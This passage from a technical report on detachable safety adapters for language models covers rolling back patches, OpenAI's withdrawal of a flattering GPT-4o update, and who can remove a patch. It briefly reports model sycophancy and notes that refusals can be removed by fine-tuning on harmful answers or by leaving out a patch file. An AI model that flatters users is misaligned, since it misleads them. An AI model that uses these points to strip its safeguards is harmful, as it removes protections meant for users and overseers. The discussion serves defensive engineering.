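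The company can test M + P₂ and keep it if it passes, withdraw both patches, or leave P₁ in place while it trains a new P₂ on M alone. It needs a record of which patches were active during training to know that it has to make this choice.

Replacing P₁ with a newer version raises the same problem, so P₂'s record should name the exact version of P₁ it was trained with. In a long chain, one change can affect many patches. If a vendor trains each of ten patches with all earlier ones attached, withdrawing the fourth affects the six that came after it. Independently trained patches have not adapted to one another, but the remaining set still needs testing after a withdrawal.

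### Evidence on removing one patch from a set

No published study appears to have trained several patches for different safety risks while they were attached to the same model, then withdrawn one and measured how the rest performed. Arif and colleagues describe their patches as reversible and easy to roll back. Their main results include the stacked pair of prefixes but not the second prefix alone, which would test this claim.

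Peng and colleagues write that MOSAIC's categories can be added or removed, but their experiments on changing the set only add categories. Their main tests offer some indirect evidence that removal works, since control tokens worked well with one to four categories active. If the same trained tokens were used for every number of categories, as the training method suggests, then switching one off moves the model from one trained combination to another. That would be an advantage of joint training, at least for refusals of mild subjects.

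When modules are trained separately, comparing a model with and without one of them already tests its removal. Aharon and colleagues' audit came close to this by replacing the faulty adapters in a merge with sound ones. This cut the drop on GSM8K from about 22 points to 9, mostly because it removed an adapter for the wrong version of Llama. *WeAct* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a library of skills. Adding a programming adapter while keeping the existing adapters fixed raised three scores from 26.5, 40.0 and 14.0 to 29.0, 40.5 and 16.0. Removing that adapter should therefore take away little beyond its own contribution, but these modules were not designed to make a model refuse requests.

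*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) provides the most direct test of removal, using corrections to facts. Each correction has a key that the software uses to match it to relevant questions. In the published examples, deleting a key restored the model's original answer, and corrections whose keys remained still worked. This is good evidence that routed modules can be removed cleanly when they apply to different questions, but safety patches often apply to the same request, and one could have adapted to another.

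*From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates LoRA as "fully reversible" in a comparison of ways to adapt models. The rating is reasonable for a single unmerged adapter on an unchanged base, but the comparison cites no experiment to support it. The rating also does not establish that the other adapters in a set will behave well after one is removed.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows what reversing an entire model version involves. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

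The company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A vendor withdrawing a patch could make the same mistake if it tests only for the fault that led to the withdrawal.

Restoring the old version also reversed changes that may have been useful. The update combined three changes, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. If the flattery came from the combination, as OpenAI suspected, removing one change might have been enough to stop it. But the changes were combined in one model, so OpenAI could not switch them off separately. If each had been a detachable module, the company could have tested all eight combinations.

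The older version had an advantage over any new combination because it had already been in use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Removing one module from the update might have kept more of the improvements but would have produced a model that nobody had used. In an emergency, a patch vendor should likewise return to the last complete set that worked, even if this also removes a harmless patch.

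OpenAI later acknowledged that its release notes had too little information about the changes and promised to describe known limitations in future updates. Customers who combine their own patches with a vendor's model need this information even more, because an unannounced change to that model can affect every patch they have installed.

### An order for rolling back

For a patch that is causing serious harm, the vendor should restore the last good set immediately and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, a careful withdrawal could follow this order:

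1. Limit the harm while the work goes on, for example with a system prompt or a filter, and stop all other updates.
2. Save the current configuration and examples of the fault, so that engineers can reproduce it later.
3. Check the release record for patches trained with the faulty one, routers that select it and models that contain it in merged form.
4. Build the new set from clean files on a separate server.
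5. Test the new set on the risk that the withdrawn patch used to reduce, the target risks of all remaining patches, over-refusal and general ability. Include attacks as well as direct requests.
6. If a risk returns, put another safeguard in place before removing the patch.
7. Move a small share of traffic to the new set, watch for faults, and then move the rest. Clear old caches and stored keys and values.
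8. Confirm the removal, mark the version as withdrawn and tell customers which risk may have returned.

Step 5 needs a baseline for each risk. After the company withdraws its toxicity patch, the toxicity rate should rise to about that of M with the bias patch alone. If the record has no score for that combination, the company can compare the new rate with M's. A rate higher than M's would suggest that the bias patch had learned to counteract the toxicity patch.

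A vendor can do much of this testing before anything goes wrong. The earlier plan of 57 runs for ten independently trained adapters includes no set of nine. Testing the withdrawal of each patch would bring the total to 67 runs, and the vendor would then know which nine-patch sets it could use at short notice.

Step 8 requires more than a message that the server has unloaded the patch. The vendor can run a fixed list of prompts through the live model and through a clean copy with only the intended patches, using the same hardware and software, and compare their next-token probabilities. The KL divergence should be zero, apart from small numerical differences. A larger value suggests that the old patch is still active somewhere or that the server has loaded the wrong file.

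A new version of a patch needs similar checks, because replacing the old version also withdraws it. *WeAct* continued training a writing adapter on new examples, and the adapter's published writing scores rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points. A vendor of safety patches should run all of the old version's tests on the new one, since the average score can rise even when the new version fails to refuse some harmful requests that the old one refused.

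### Who can detach a patch

A vendor can correct a faulty patch by detaching it. If the vendor learns that its toxicity patch blocks lessons about hate speech, it can remove the patch the same day and leave the base model as it was. If full fine-tuning had spread the fault through the weights, the vendor would have to return to an older copy of the model or train it further. Easy withdrawal also makes it less risky to release a patch before the next model is ready.

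Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the patch. On a hosted service, the vendor decides which patches run, if it restricts access to the controls. vLLM's guide warns that allowing adapter changes on a running server is risky in production, because users may be able to take part in managing the adapters. When customers run the model on their own machines, the vendor can require the patch by contract or supply software that won't start without it, but it cannot force customers to keep using that software.

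Building safety into the weights gives only limited protection against the same people. In the single-example repair experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful answers removed most of its refusals. Still, fine-tuning takes some data, skill and computing time, while leaving out a patch file takes almost none. A wrong path or a failed download can also leave the file out by accident.

A patch is therefore useful for customers who want a safer model, but it is a poor way to restrain those who don't. Before releasing weights, a vendor should judge the risk of serious misuse by testing the model without its patches, because a detachable patch does not make a model safe to release if it is too dangerous without one.

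The same property could be useful if the removable part held a dangerous ability instead of a safeguard. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains models whose capabilities sit in separate modules. Anyone given only the core model would lack those capabilities, and leaving out a file would make the model less capable rather than less safe. The paper's sample outputs are short, simple stories, which are far from showing that a vendor could isolate dangerous knowledge in a large model.
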